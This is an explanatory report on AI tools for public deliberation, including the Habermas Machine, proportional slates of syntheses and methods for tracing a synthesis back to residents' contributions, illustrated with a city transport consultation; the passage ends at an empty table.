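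Participants themselves reported less change. After 60 per cent of rounds they said their view had not changed, and after 30 per cent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as better expressing what they now thought. Perhaps the machine often put a view they already held into better words, or added points they had not considered and were happy to accept.

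### The weight of minority views

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with some disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. This could mean that people found the majority's reasons better, or that the statements left out the minority's reasons. The team therefore measured how much each side's opinions had influenced the statements.

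The researchers converted each opinion and statement into an embedding and estimated its position on a line between "no" and "yes" to the question. They then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position. The minority averaged 29 per cent of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. For example, if "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, and the majority's opinions average 0.9 and the minority's 0.1, the initial statement would be at about 0.67 and the revised one at about 0.61.

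This supports the claim that the machine did not ignore dissenters and that critiques helped them, but only for dissent on a yes-or-no question. If the question were "Should the city spend more on buses?", the woman who wants ramps would probably answer yes, as would most other residents. The analysis would then count her as part of the majority, and a statement that never mentioned ramps could still get a perfect score. Even for yes-or-no positions, the embeddings are a rough measure, since they account for about 41 per cent of the variation in participants' own ratings.

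The size of the groups also limits the result. In a group of five, a minority of one is 20 per cent, while the 12 residents in the transport case are 6 per cent of 200. The team expects the method to work for hundreds of people with models that can take in more text, but did not test this. One proposal is for the machine to find common ground within small tables, then among clusters of tables, and so on, with participants able to inspect the statements at each level. In the transport case, though, most tables would have none of the 12 residents, and a demand included in its own table's statement could still be dropped at any later level.

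### A representative sample and an old model

Most participants came from an online platform where people do paid tasks. To check whether the results held for the general population, the team had the Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, select 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and the retirement age. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and agreement within groups rose again. The organisers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which normally take up much of a real one.

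On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The team tested whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test could have missed a modest effect. Every group also used the machine, so these questions had no comparison group. A public body should assume that a drafting tool may change opinions as well as record them.

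These results date from 2023, and the machine runs on Chinchilla, a model Google DeepMind introduced in 2022. The team found that their specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much newer and larger model that was given only written instructions. Both models are now several generations out of date. Current models probably write better statements, but a buyer would have to test whether they also predict a particular person's ranking better. Anthis and colleagues (2026), some of them from Google DeepMind, studied agents that divided budgets on people's behalf, so their study does not replicate this one.

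The evidence also comes mainly from the people who built the machine. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance and published the questions and participants' responses, which makes selective reporting harder. But Palomo Hernández (2025) points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that, when he wrote, nobody outside the design team had used the machine and all its uses had been experiments.

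### Endorsement without conversation

Several critics accept the experimental results but doubt that they show successful deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that deliberation is a social process. When people disagree face to face, they learn which values underlie the other side's position, and they may come to respect someone they still think is wrong. People who exchange texts with a machine don't meet the other side in this way, so their endorsement shows only that they can accept a wording. Sætra adds that the experiments did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) similarly questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive that agreement is, and what kind of rationality it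 assumes.

Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation gives up body language and the chance to form relationships, but they argue that it also removes some of the social pressure and unequal speaking time that spoil many discussions. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This partly answers the objection, since people can learn another person's reasons from a text, but it doesn't address Sætra's point about how they regard that person afterwards.

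The objection is strong if a city replaces a discussion with the machine, and equally strong if a human mediator writes the statement from private letters. It is much weaker if residents receive the draft and then argue about it in person. In the transport consultation, most residents would otherwise have sent in a form and heard nothing about anyone else's views, so a draft to respond to might bring them closer to a discussion.

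People may also accept a statement too readily because a machine wrote it. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants trusted the machine because it seemed objective and because they misunderstood design choices such as the voting rule and the model's training. Sætra proposes testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they believe a human wrote them. Until someone does this, part of the machine's 56 per cent could reflect its apparent neutrality. The same concern applies to any synthesis labelled as AI, including an ordinary summary.

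### What the machine optimises for

Palomo Hernández makes the more basic criticism that the design builds in one conception of democracy and presents it as neutral. In this conception, a good process is efficient, fair and scalable and ends in agreement. The machine takes people's preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them. In deliberative theory, however, people are supposed to work out in discussion what their preferences should be.

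He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. His evidence is a 2022 predecessor, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version uses rankings instead, which can change the winner. Suppose three people would rate the ramp draft 7, 3 and 3 out of 7 and the broad draft 1, 4 and 4. The ramp draft has the higher average, 4.3 against 3, but the broad draft wins under the Schulze method because two of the three people prefer it. Rankings make it harder to gain influence by exaggerating, but they also leave out how much more the ramps matter to the woman who needs them.

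The charge of utilitarianism therefore does not fit the newer system, but the broader point holds because somebody still had to choose the rule. The designers regard the rule as something organisers can change, for instance to give minorities more weight. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, the ramp draft would win, because its lowest rating is 3 and the broad draft's is 1. Anyone who selects one text for a group faces the same choice of rule. Human editors usually make it without writing the rule down, so in that respect the machine is easier to criticise.

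Palomo Hernández's main objection is that the machine makes agreement a necessary result. Habermas thought people in a discussion should be open to agreement, but he described consensus as unattainable and held that every outcome must remain open to challenge. On this view, a discussion can succeed by showing that two positions are irreconcilable. The machine cannot end that way because it always returns a winning statement, even if that statement is only the least unpopular of 16 bad drafts.

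Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe the range of opinions, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Members of the team have since suggested that a statement could record what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, and serve as the agenda for another discussion. Such a statement would answer much of the objection. But the machine selects for predicted approval, and the winning statement need not mention any dispute. If a vague sentence offends fewer people than an honest account of the disagreement, it will tend to win, as the broad draft did in the example.

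Any statement chosen for its popularity has this weakness, whoever writes it. Organisers can reduce it by requiring the statement to list unresolved disagreements and by setting a minimum level of support, below which the tool reports that it found no acceptable text. The minimum should apply to participants' actual support, because the tool has already maximised predicted support.

### People as individuals, and who sets the question

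Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design also narrows politics, because participants only give opinions and rate texts, alone and in private. The design has no role for parties, unions or campaign groups, which he thinks are indispensable for connecting a small discussion with the wider public. In the transport case, a disability organisation might know that the city promised working ramps five years ago. Twelve residents writing separately may not know this, and they cannot discover through the machine that they have a common cause.

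The designers answer this criticism by proposing to make the machine one part of a larger process that includes a balanced range of stakeholders. That would help if organisers did it. But most public consultations already ask people for their views one at a time, so the criticism is more about how a city consults its residents than how it drafts a statement. Whether or not it uses the machine, the city could let organisations contribute and invite the 12 to meet. The criticism would apply in full if the city used the machine to replace an assembly where people already meet.

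Palomo Hernández also criticises how the researchers chose the questions. A language model generated them from 175 examples written by the researchers, who removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. In a real democratic process, this would give a company control over the agenda. This criticism applies only to the experiments, however. As he acknowledges, the questions are not strictly part of the machine, and a city or its residents could choose their own.

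### When a group needs one text

A single statement is the right output when the group has to act on one wording. Tessler and colleagues mention contracts, diplomatic negotiations and constitutional conventions, where several parallel texts would leave the task unfinished. The same is true of a housing cooperative that must adopt one set of rules for its shared garden. Its members will have to compromise anyway, so it makes sense to look for the wording that most of them can accept. The members who will be bound by the rules can also vote them down.

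These conditions make vagueness easier to deal with, though they don't remove it. Someone who has to sign a text has much more reason to ask what "inclusive" obliges the parties to do than a participant in an experiment who will never see the statement again. Negotiators may still choose vague words to postpone a dispute they cannot settle, but they do so knowingly.

The transport consultation doesn't meet the conditions. None of the 200 residents has to sign anything, and the councillors need to know where residents differ as well as where they agree. A single statement would hide the conflict between ramps, bus frequency and parking that the councillors have to resolve, so several syntheses would serve them better. But if the 12 residents who argue for disability access want to send the council a joint demand, they need one text that all 12 will sign. A tool that drafts it and revises it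 in response to their critiques could save them several evenings.

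## Presenting several syntheses instead of one

A supplier that promises a city "several syntheses" could deliver one interpretation of the contributions in several wordings, competing interpretations of the same contributions, or a slate (a short set of texts that each represent a different part of the group). These protect against different failures, so the contract should specify which one the city is buying.

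### Wordings, readings and slates

Generating alternative wordings protects against a badly written draft. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one run may produce a clear text and the next a clumsy one. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, a model mediates between AI agents that stand in for lawmakers. It writes several candidate statements from the same positions, and the candidates differ only because of this randomness. The researchers call the set a slate, so a buyer can't tell from that word alone whether a tool offers more than alternative wordings. The Habermas Machine's 16 candidates are also alternative wordings.

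Adding drafts from one model helps less than adding independent drafts would. Suppose each draft has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out the ramps. If the omissions were independent, the chance that all five drafts left them out would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. But if the drafts leave out the ramps because an earlier program filed the 12 access contributions under "service quality", all five will probably do so together. The chance then stays close to 30 per cent, and agreement between the drafts is no evidence that they are right.

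Presenting several syntheses protects against a questionable interpretation. One reading of the transport contributions could be that residents want cheaper and more frequent buses. Another could be that they doubt the city will maintain what it already has, since they mention broken ramps, cancelled services and potholes in the cycle lanes. Both could be accurate, but they suggest different priorities, and councillors who see only one won't know there was a choice. To get syntheses that differ in substance, the city has to change something such as the instructions, the model or the way the software sorts the material, rather than just rerun the same process. Different models may still share errors if they were trained on much of the same text. A person who reads a sample of the contributions before seeing any draft provides a more independent check.

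A slate of several syntheses protects against leaving out the views of part of the group, because its texts may contradict each other and each has to satisfy only the people it represents. It offers no special protection against misreading participants' views, since one model may have written every text. A slate is useful because designers can define fair representation and check whether the slate provides it.

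### Two queries and a greedy rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options, such as the candidates in an election. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends it to texts that nobody has written yet. The method sends a language model two kinds of query.

The discriminative query predicts how much a given person would agree with a given text. The model reads the person's answers to a survey, including their ratings of a few sample texts, and estimates their rating of a new one. If it gives ratings of 3 and 4 an equal chance, the prediction is 3.5. In a later survey, 100 Americans described their views on abortion and rated five texts from 0 to 6. To test the query, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had the model predict it. The predictions were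 off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The generative query produces a text for a subgroup. Given a set of people and a number r, it should return the text whose r-th highest approval rating in the set is as high as possible. If r is 1, the text can be tailored to one person. If r is the size of the set, the text has to please the least satisfied member, so it tends to include only what everyone can accept.

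No program can search every possible text, so in practice the query is approximate. When Fish and colleagues gave the model everyone's opinions at once, it tended to write bland texts. They then had it write drafts for different subsets of people, including clusters with similar opinions, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings. Over 50 trials, drafts for like-minded clusters did best on average, but the best draft was one of these only about a third of the time. This is a good reason to vary whose contributions the model reads for each draft.

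A greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without planning ahead, uses the two queries to build a slate. For five texts and 200 residents, it first divides 200 by 5 to get a quota of 40. It queries for the text whose 40th-highest rating among the residents is as high as possible, adds that text to the slate, and removes the 40 residents with the highest predicted ratings for it. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 160 residents, and so on until the slate has five texts.

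The table below shows a smaller invented example with six residents, two places on the slate and four possible texts. The quota is three, and the numbers are ratings from 0 to 6.

| Text | Commuter A | Commuter B | Commuter C | Wheelchair user | Shopkeeper A | Shopkeeper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent buses | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramps on every bus | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
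| Keep the parking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Better transport for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, the algorithm compares the third-highest rating of each text. These are 5 for frequency, 2 for ramps, 1 for parking and 4 for the broad text, so frequency wins and the three commuters leave. With three people left, the third-highest rating is now the lowest. The broad text wins with 3, because each specific text has a reader who rates it 1 or 0. The commuters get what they wanted, while the wheelchair user and the shopkeepers share a vague compromise. A third place on the slate would go to parking, and the wheelchair user would still get the broad text.

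### What the slate guarantees

Fish and colleagues prove that, if both queries were perfect, the algorithm would always satisfy a standard they call balanced justified representation. To satisfy it, there must be a way to assign everyone to a text, with equal numbers per text (give or take one), that leaves no group with a justified complaint. Let n be the number of people and k the number of texts. A group has a justified complaint if

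- it contains at least n/k people,
- all of them would rate some other possible text at a level θ or higher, and
- every one of them rates their assigned text below θ.

The proof starts with any group that is large enough and has a text its members would rate at θ or higher, and considers the first round in which the algorithm removes one of them. The whole group is still present at the start of that round, so the model could have written that text, and its 40th most favourable reader (in the transport case) would have rated it at least θ. The text that won the round did at least as well. The removed member therefore rates their assigned text at θ or higher, and the group has no complaint.

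The proof also shows that the standard is weak, because a group has no valid complaint once one of its members is satisfied. Suppose the quota is 40 and 40 residents want the same text. If one of them is happy with another text about fares, the other 39 fall short of the quota and have no valid complaint, even if none of them is satisfied.

The equal numbers matter because the older standard, justified representation, permits lopsided slates. For example, if two people want better buses and one wants parking, a slate with one text about buses and two about parking would satisfy the older standard, since everybody has a text they approve. But the one person who wants parking would get two of the three texts. Other standards fix this by adding up each person's ratings for every text, but that favours repeated compromise. If two people each rate their own specific text at 3 and the other's at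 0, while both rate two vague texts at 2, those standards favour the vague pair because it gives each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation favours the specific texts, which are better for councillors who need to know where residents differ.

The guarantee also depends on how much the model reads at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the standard in every case if each generative query covers even slightly fewer than n/k people. For the transport slate, the proof applies to batches of 32 contributions. With larger random samples, the guarantee holds with high probability if opinions have some structure, and the sample size needed does not grow with the number of participants. A supplier that processes contributions in small batches should therefore explain how it finds groups whose members are spread across several batches.

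### Five texts about chatbots

Fish and colleagues tried the method in November 2023 on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They surveyed 100 US residents, with a mix of ages, genders and races, and generated five texts from the answers. Each text named the most important rule for chatbots, with a reason and an example. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the texts, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each text, choosing the assignment with the best overall match. Of the 100 raters, 75 said their assigned text captured their opinion perfectly and 18 said it mostly did.

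This is fairly strong evidence, because the ratings came from people whose answers the model had never seen. But the researchers assigned people to texts after seeing the ratings, which makes the slate look better. Four of the five texts were also about privacy and users' control over their data. The repetition reflects the original answers, in which 72 of the first 100 people raised at least one of these subjects, but a reader might have learned as much from two texts. In a later pilot on abortion, the researchers compared their slate with one that a model had written from a single prompt. At most 6 of 100 people preferred any one text from the simpler slate to the text they had been assigned from the researchers' slate, and at most 12 did in the reverse comparison. A justified complaint requires 20 people, so this comparison revealed none against either slate.

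Of the seven people in the chatbot survey who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of sharing data outweighed the risks. Fish and colleagues do not see this as a reason to doubt the slate, because standards of this kind protect only large groups with similar views. These seven people made up 7 per cent of respondents, slightly more than the 6 per cent of transport participants who argued for disability access. The city would have to decide whether it could accept the same reasoning if its slate represented those participants poorly.

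### Paying for texts in words

The original method was hard to use because organisers had to fix the number of texts in advance without controlling their length, and because its guarantee assumed perfect queries. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addressed both problems. Organisers now set a budget for the whole slate, such as 500 words, and each participant in effect controls an equal share of it. With n people and a budget of B words, a group can claim a text of c words if it has at least c × n / B members. For example, with 200 residents and a 500-word budget, a 60-word text needs 24 supporters.

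The new standard adapts balanced justified representation to these costs. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate it with ten people, nine of whom share an opinion while the tenth holds the opposite one. A slate with two short texts of equal length would give everyone a text they like, but it would make the opinions look equally common. Their standard requires the texts for the majority opinion to fill nine-tenths of the budget.

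The algorithm starts by looking for texts that people would agree with very strongly. At each level of agreement, it tries different lengths and adds a text if it has enough supporters for its length. It then removes only the required number of supporters. When no length works, it accepts a lower level of agreement. A group with very similar views can therefore get a short text early, and nobody has to choose the number of texts.

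Boehmer and colleagues also calculate how errors weaken the guarantee. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points. The generative query may return a text that supporters rate δ points lower than the best one, that attracts only a fraction γ of the possible supporters, or that is only as good as the best text within a fraction μ of the word limit. They included the last error because GPT-4o, the model they used, often wrote less than the limit allowed. With these errors, a group may have to be 1/(γμ) times as large before the guarantee applies, and its members may get a text up to 2β + δ points worse than the one they could have had.

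For example, if γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.75, a claim that normally needs 12 people needs 20. If β and δ are both 1, members can lose up to three points, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 6. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do much better with such imperfect queries. In simulations with perfect queries, their full algorithm never broke the strict standard. When ratings were off by up to one point and the other errors were modest, it broke the standard in 45 of 100 cases, though less badly than the theory allows. A supplier that advertises "provable fairness" should therefore have to report its error rates.

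### How PROSE performed

PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, is the team's working version of the algorithm. It needs only the participants' texts and a word budget. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a contraceptive and one about a weight-loss medicine, with a budget of 160 words per slate. A fourth test used comments by 41 people in a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a budget of 164 words.

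The evaluation compared PROSE with four simpler methods. The first was a version of PROSE that produced five texts of any length. The second clustered similar contributions and wrote a text for each cluster. The third gave GPT-4o all the contributions in a single prompt, and the fourth gave it only the topic. Scores run from 1 to 6, where 3 means a text captures most of a person's opinion and reasoning, with some omissions or contradictions.

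| Method | Contraceptive, even mix of ratings | Contraceptive, uneven mix | Weight-loss medicine | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five texts of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with contributions | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average every time, although two of its leads on the weight-loss reviews were small enough to be chance. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants also did better with PROSE, scoring up to about 3, compared with up to about 2 for most of the other methods. The five longer texts used two to three times as many words as PROSE's slates but represented people less well. On the weight-loss reviews, the model scored higher when given only the topic than when given every contribution.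 A slate can therefore look representative even if it isn't based on any contributions, so councillors shouldn't judge one by how plausible it sounds.

GPT-4o, not the reviewers or residents, scored how well each text matched each person. It had different instructions for this task, but the same model had also written the texts. Boehmer and colleagues checked this rater against the real votes of 51 Polis users. For 84 per cent of them, it gave a higher average score to statements they had supported than to those they had opposed. This is useful, but the rater failed a fairly easy test for about one person in six. The rater's scores and PROSE's own predictions had little correlation beyond this, which reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it.

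The slates also show what fits in a small share of the budget. The Bowling Green slate has 19 short texts, including six on traffic and three on internet access. It has nothing on disability access, whereas the single-prompt slate, which scored lower, includes a request for accessible transport for older and disabled residents. One of the contraceptive slates ends with a text that is just the word "Disappointing". Whoever that text represents has a place on the slate, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

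### Twelve residents and a guaranteed minimum

With five equal texts, the 12 residents who argue for disability access are well below the quota of 40. Their concern might still appear in a text if other residents care about ramps too, but the method doesn't guarantee it. As in the six-person example, they could be grouped in the last round with people who share little with them, and get a text that none of the 40 minds very much. The city would need 17 equal texts to lower the quota to 12.

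A 500-word budget works better because each resident controls 2.5 words, so the 12 together can claim 30. That is enough for a specific demand: "Every new bus must have a ramp that passengers can use unaided, and the city must repair broken ramps on existing buses within a month, even if this delays services." A 100-word budget would give them six words: "Every bus needs a working ramp."

The 12 are guaranteed 30 words only if they agree on a text and the model recognises that they do. With the error rates in the earlier example, the guarantee covers only 17 words. The guarantee also fails if one of the 12 is equally happy with a text about bus frequency, although the other 11 could still claim a slightly shorter text of their own.

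So proportionality does not by itself protect small groups, because their share may be too small to use. It also gives everyone equal weight, regardless of what is at stake for them, although a missing ramp keeps the woman who uses a wheelchair off the bus altogether. If disabled residents found the consultation hard to take part in, 6 per cent understates the share of people in the city who need ramps.

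Alternatively, the city could guarantee every qualifying group at least 60 words, however few its members. The group of 12 would then have 12 per cent of the slate, twice its share of the participants. The other 188 residents would have 440 words instead of 470, so a group of 47 would lose about seven words. If only one group is this small, the slight distortion is worth accepting, because the group's text can then include a reason as well as a demand.

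The minimum quickly uses up the word budget as the number of groups grows. Eight groups of 12 would take 480 words, leaving 20 for the other 104 residents. A minimum also rewards splitting. A parking campaign with 48 supporters could claim 120 words as one group but 240 as four. The city therefore has to decide who qualifies before it sees the contributions. It could limit the minimum to people whose ability to use the service at all depends on the plan, and cap the total at a fifth of the budget. Alternatively, it could keep the slate proportional and print small groups' texts in a separate, clearly marked section, though busy councillors may skip that section.

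Designers can also try to protect small groups within a single text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each word fragment as a collective decision guided by a fairness rule, such as raising the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. This might lead a consensus statement to mention ramps, but the councillors would still see only one text.

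### Putting a slate in front of councillors

A slate takes more effort to use than one statement. The word budget limits its length, and most people can read 500 words in a few minutes, but comparing the texts is harder, especially when several make nearly the same point, as six do about traffic in Bowling Green. The city could limit the slate to seven texts and have an editor merge near-duplicates and show their combined support beside the new text. Merging would lose some detail, so the people behind the original texts should approve the new wording. Fish and colleagues measured how well a slate represents people, and Boehmer and colleagues estimated it. Neither team tested how well a busy official understands a slate, so the city should try one on a few councillors first.

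The councillors may also pick the text they like and quote it as what residents want. They can do this with any report, but a slate makes it easier because each text is already a polished paragraph. Before the councillors see a slate, officials can run the tool ten times and publish the slate that suits them. The city can make both harder by publishing a selection rule before it collects contributions. The rule should state the word budget, any minimum, the number of runs and how the city will choose between them. Each text should also carry a note that it represents part of the group, so that anyone who quotes it without the note is visibly misusing it.

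*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which is about choosing arguments to show people in deliberative polls, is stricter. It would let a language model help write and label material but leave the selection to open rules. Someone who disputes a slate can then point to a label they think is wrong, without having to argue about how the model works internally. The greedy algorithm is an open rule, but it relies on predicted ratings that residents cannot check. The city could fix this by having the tool draft 15 texts, asking all 200 residents to rate them, and applying the algorithm to the real ratings. Anyone with the anonymised ratings could then recalculate the slate.

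Rating 15 texts is a fair amount of work, and residents who drop out would leave gaps. Fish and colleagues suggest a lighter check, in which participants vote on the finished slate and some rival texts. If the votes show that a group large enough to be entitled to a text has a justified complaint, the organisers repeat the process or choose from the texts already voted on.

Votes also help prevent false balance, the impression that positions printed side by side have similar support. Making the popular texts longer is a clumsy way to prevent this, since few readers will infer support from a word count. Figures beside each text are clearer. The city should show how many residents raised the point and how many agree with the text when asked, rather than the share of the group each text represents. On a slate of five equal texts, that share is 20 per cent by design, regardless of how many people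 agree with each text. The transport slate might look like this, with invented figures and shortened texts.

| Text | Raised it | Agree when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Run buses every ten minutes on the main routes | 47 | 158 |
| Put a working ramp on every bus, even if this delays extra services | 12 | 139 |
| Cut fares for everyone under 25 | 47 | 121 |
| Build protected cycle lanes on the main roads | 47 | 84 |
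| Keep all the parking near the shops | 47 | 76 |

The two columns can differ a great deal. Only 12 people thought of ramps, but most residents support them once someone else raises the subject. Councillors who saw only the first column might dismiss ramps as a concern of 6 per cent. If the second figure had also been low, printing it could have hurt the 12, so the city should add a line on who the proposal affects and how. Support figures don't show whether a text is true, so staff should check any factual claim, such as that most ramps are broken, and print the result.

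The table lists the texts by agreement to make it easier to read, but the councillors' version should use a random order. The greedy algorithm's order isn't neutral, since it adds the texts with the strongest agreement first. On screen, each councillor can get a different order. For paper copies, the city can draw one order by lot and say that it did. It should also not mark any text as recommended, because the mark could sway readers regardless of the content. Random order spreads the advantage of coming first, but it can't ensure that councillors read past the top text.

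Finally, a slate does not make the decision. Boehmer and colleagues intend their slates at most to inform decisions, which is enough for the transport consultation because the councillors have to decide anyway. But five texts can leave the councillors unsure what they are deciding. A note under the slate should name the conflicts that the residents did not resolve: "Cycle lanes and parking compete for the same space on the main roads. The city can afford either new ramps or more frequent buses next year, but not both." The second sentence depends on the city's budget, so a member of staff has to write or check it. Residents from each side should also check the note, in case it plays down the conflict.

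## Tracing a synthesis back to what people said

A slate with support figures beside each text is only as reliable as the links from it to what people said. Participants, the deciding body and outsiders need to check different things about a synthesis, so a tool can be inspectable for one group but not the others.

### Three people and their questions

The woman who left the message about ramps wants to know what happened to her point, but she may not be able to find out from published records. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes a research programme that used AI to involve residents in designing urban spaces. The project documents explain how the team used residents' labels to train and evaluate a model, but they don't let anyone trace a particular piece of feedback to a particular change.

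A councillor reading a synthesis wants to know how many people made each point. A model that writes "many residents" has not necessarily counted anyone, so the software should calculate the number from stored links between the synthesis and residents' comments. The research tool in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) similarly computes its counts from a database instead of letting the model estimate them. The software should count people rather than comments, because one resident may complain about ramps four times.

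An auditor, such as an ombudsman, judge or journalist, wants to know whether the same inputs would produce the same text. If they wouldn't, the councillors are reading one of several accounts the tool could have produced, and somebody may have picked it.

Publishing a tool's code is not enough to let people trace a synthesis back to what they said. The British government's AI team has published the code of Consult, its program for sorting consultation responses. A respondent who reads it can learn how the program assigns themes, but not which themes it assigned to her response or how many people share them. An auditor would also need the contributions, the instructions, the settings and the exact model. The model's name alone helps even less, and the model may no longer be available. During the work on *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for tracing text to its sources, one of the models the researchers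 were testing was retired, and they had to switch to its successor.

### Open files and linked quotations

The simplest method is to publish the contributions beside the synthesis, with personal details removed. Anyone with a few hours can then check a claim about what 200 residents said. The published contributions don't show which of them supports which sentence, but the stronger methods depend on them because readers must be able to open the contributions that a synthesis links to.

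A tool can also attach quotations to each theme. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the European Commission's consultation on a Digital Fairness Act, which covers practices such as manipulative web design and subscription traps. A language model read each passage, named its topics and had to copy at least one exact quotation for each topic. From 4,322 submissions, it produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. A reader can pick a topic and a type of respondent and open the passages counted under them.

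When the team compared the quotations with the originals, 99.1 per cent matched and about 190 didn't. The comparison accepted near matches, so some of the matched quotations may also differ slightly from what people wrote. The figure measures how accurately quotations were copied, and the team leaves the quality of the topics to future work. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates three checks that a city would need: whether a claim has a citation, whether the quotation is verbatim, and whether the quotation supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. Software can do the first two reliably, but the third needs judgement.

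Bertaglia and colleagues also log the passages that the model does not process. Their program scores passages from attached documents and skips those that look like noise. They concede that the score works badly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements, so the program could skip a line such as "Ramps on all buses" in a disability organisation's paper. Their dashboard shows extracted topics for 4,187 of 4,324 submissions. The other 137 respondents would find nothing they wrote in the results. Some of them probably wrote nothing of substance, but nobody could tell which ones without the log.

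Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tests links on a larger scale. Consult linked responses about British disability benefits to themes, and 125 people checked the links. In the main phase, reviewers accepted all the links for 73 per cent of the 70,738 responses. For the rest, they added 19,047 links and removed 6,498. Missing links were therefore almost three times as common as wrong ones, and a councillor who relied on the uncorrected counts would usually underestimate support for a theme.

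The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because two reviewers agreed completely on only 65 per cent of responses. But both reviewers started from Consult's links and corrected them. Two people who separately edit the same draft may each stay closer to the draft than to each other, so the comparison doesn't show what the reviewers would have done without Consult's links. The evaluation also found that corrections barely changed the ranking of themes, but this check left out themes below 5 per cent, so a theme raised by 12 of 200 residents (6 per cent) would only just have been included.

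### Similarity scores and removal tests

Quotations under a theme still don't show which contribution supports which clause of the synthesis. A similarity score does this by measuring how close each clause is in meaning to each contribution. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports substantial gains over the baseline from matching a model's citations to the closest passages after the model had written its answer. This matching helps a reader find evidence, but it cannot show that the model relied on those passages, because the software selected them afterwards.

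A removal test checks for influence directly. The tool rewrites the text without a contribution, and somebody checks what changed. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one contribution at a time and fails when people agree. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, explain the failure with three documents. A and B contain the same valuable information, and C contains nothing useful. Removing either A or B changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear worthless. In the transport case, 11 requests for ramps would remain after the city removed the woman's message, so the test could show no influence for any of the 12 residents.

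The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this. It adds the documents one at a time in every possible order and averages the value each one adds. Whichever of A and B comes first adds all the value, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Twelve identical requests would each get a twelfth. The drawback is that n documents require 2ⁿ − 1 different summaries. The eight product reviews in each of Ye and Yoganarasimhan's tests require 255, and 200 contributions would require about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

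Their shortcut is to group similar documents, calculate a value for each group and divide it equally among the members. They also tested rules that need less computation. Crediting each review by its relevance to the question missed the Shapley value by more than 30 per cent on average, and crediting all reviews equally missed it by more than 150 per cent. At least for product reviews, then, relevance is a poor measure of how much a document influenced the answer.

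A city can use the grouping without most of the mathematics by removing all 12 access contributions together and checking whether the text still mentions ramps. This takes one test per theme instead of one per resident. The woman would learn whether her group's messages made a difference, though not what her own message did. The test depends on the sorting, since a request for ramps filed under another theme would stay in and could be enough for the text to still mention them.

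### A pipeline on paper

Zaghouani combines these methods in a five-stage pipeline, which is detailed enough to serve as a specification:

1. The software splits the synthesis into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens (words or word fragments).
2. A model that reads a clause and a contribution together scores how similar they are.
3. The system removes the likely sources of a clause, regenerates the clause and measures the change.
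4. The system records cases where one participant explicitly refers to another.
5. It assigns each link a confidence score, which depends on how well the similarity and removal evidence agree.

Readers can use the stored links to trace a clause to the contributions that influenced it, or a contribution to the clauses it influenced. Each answer includes a margin of error. For example, a result might show that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09.

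| Estimate | 500 participants | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
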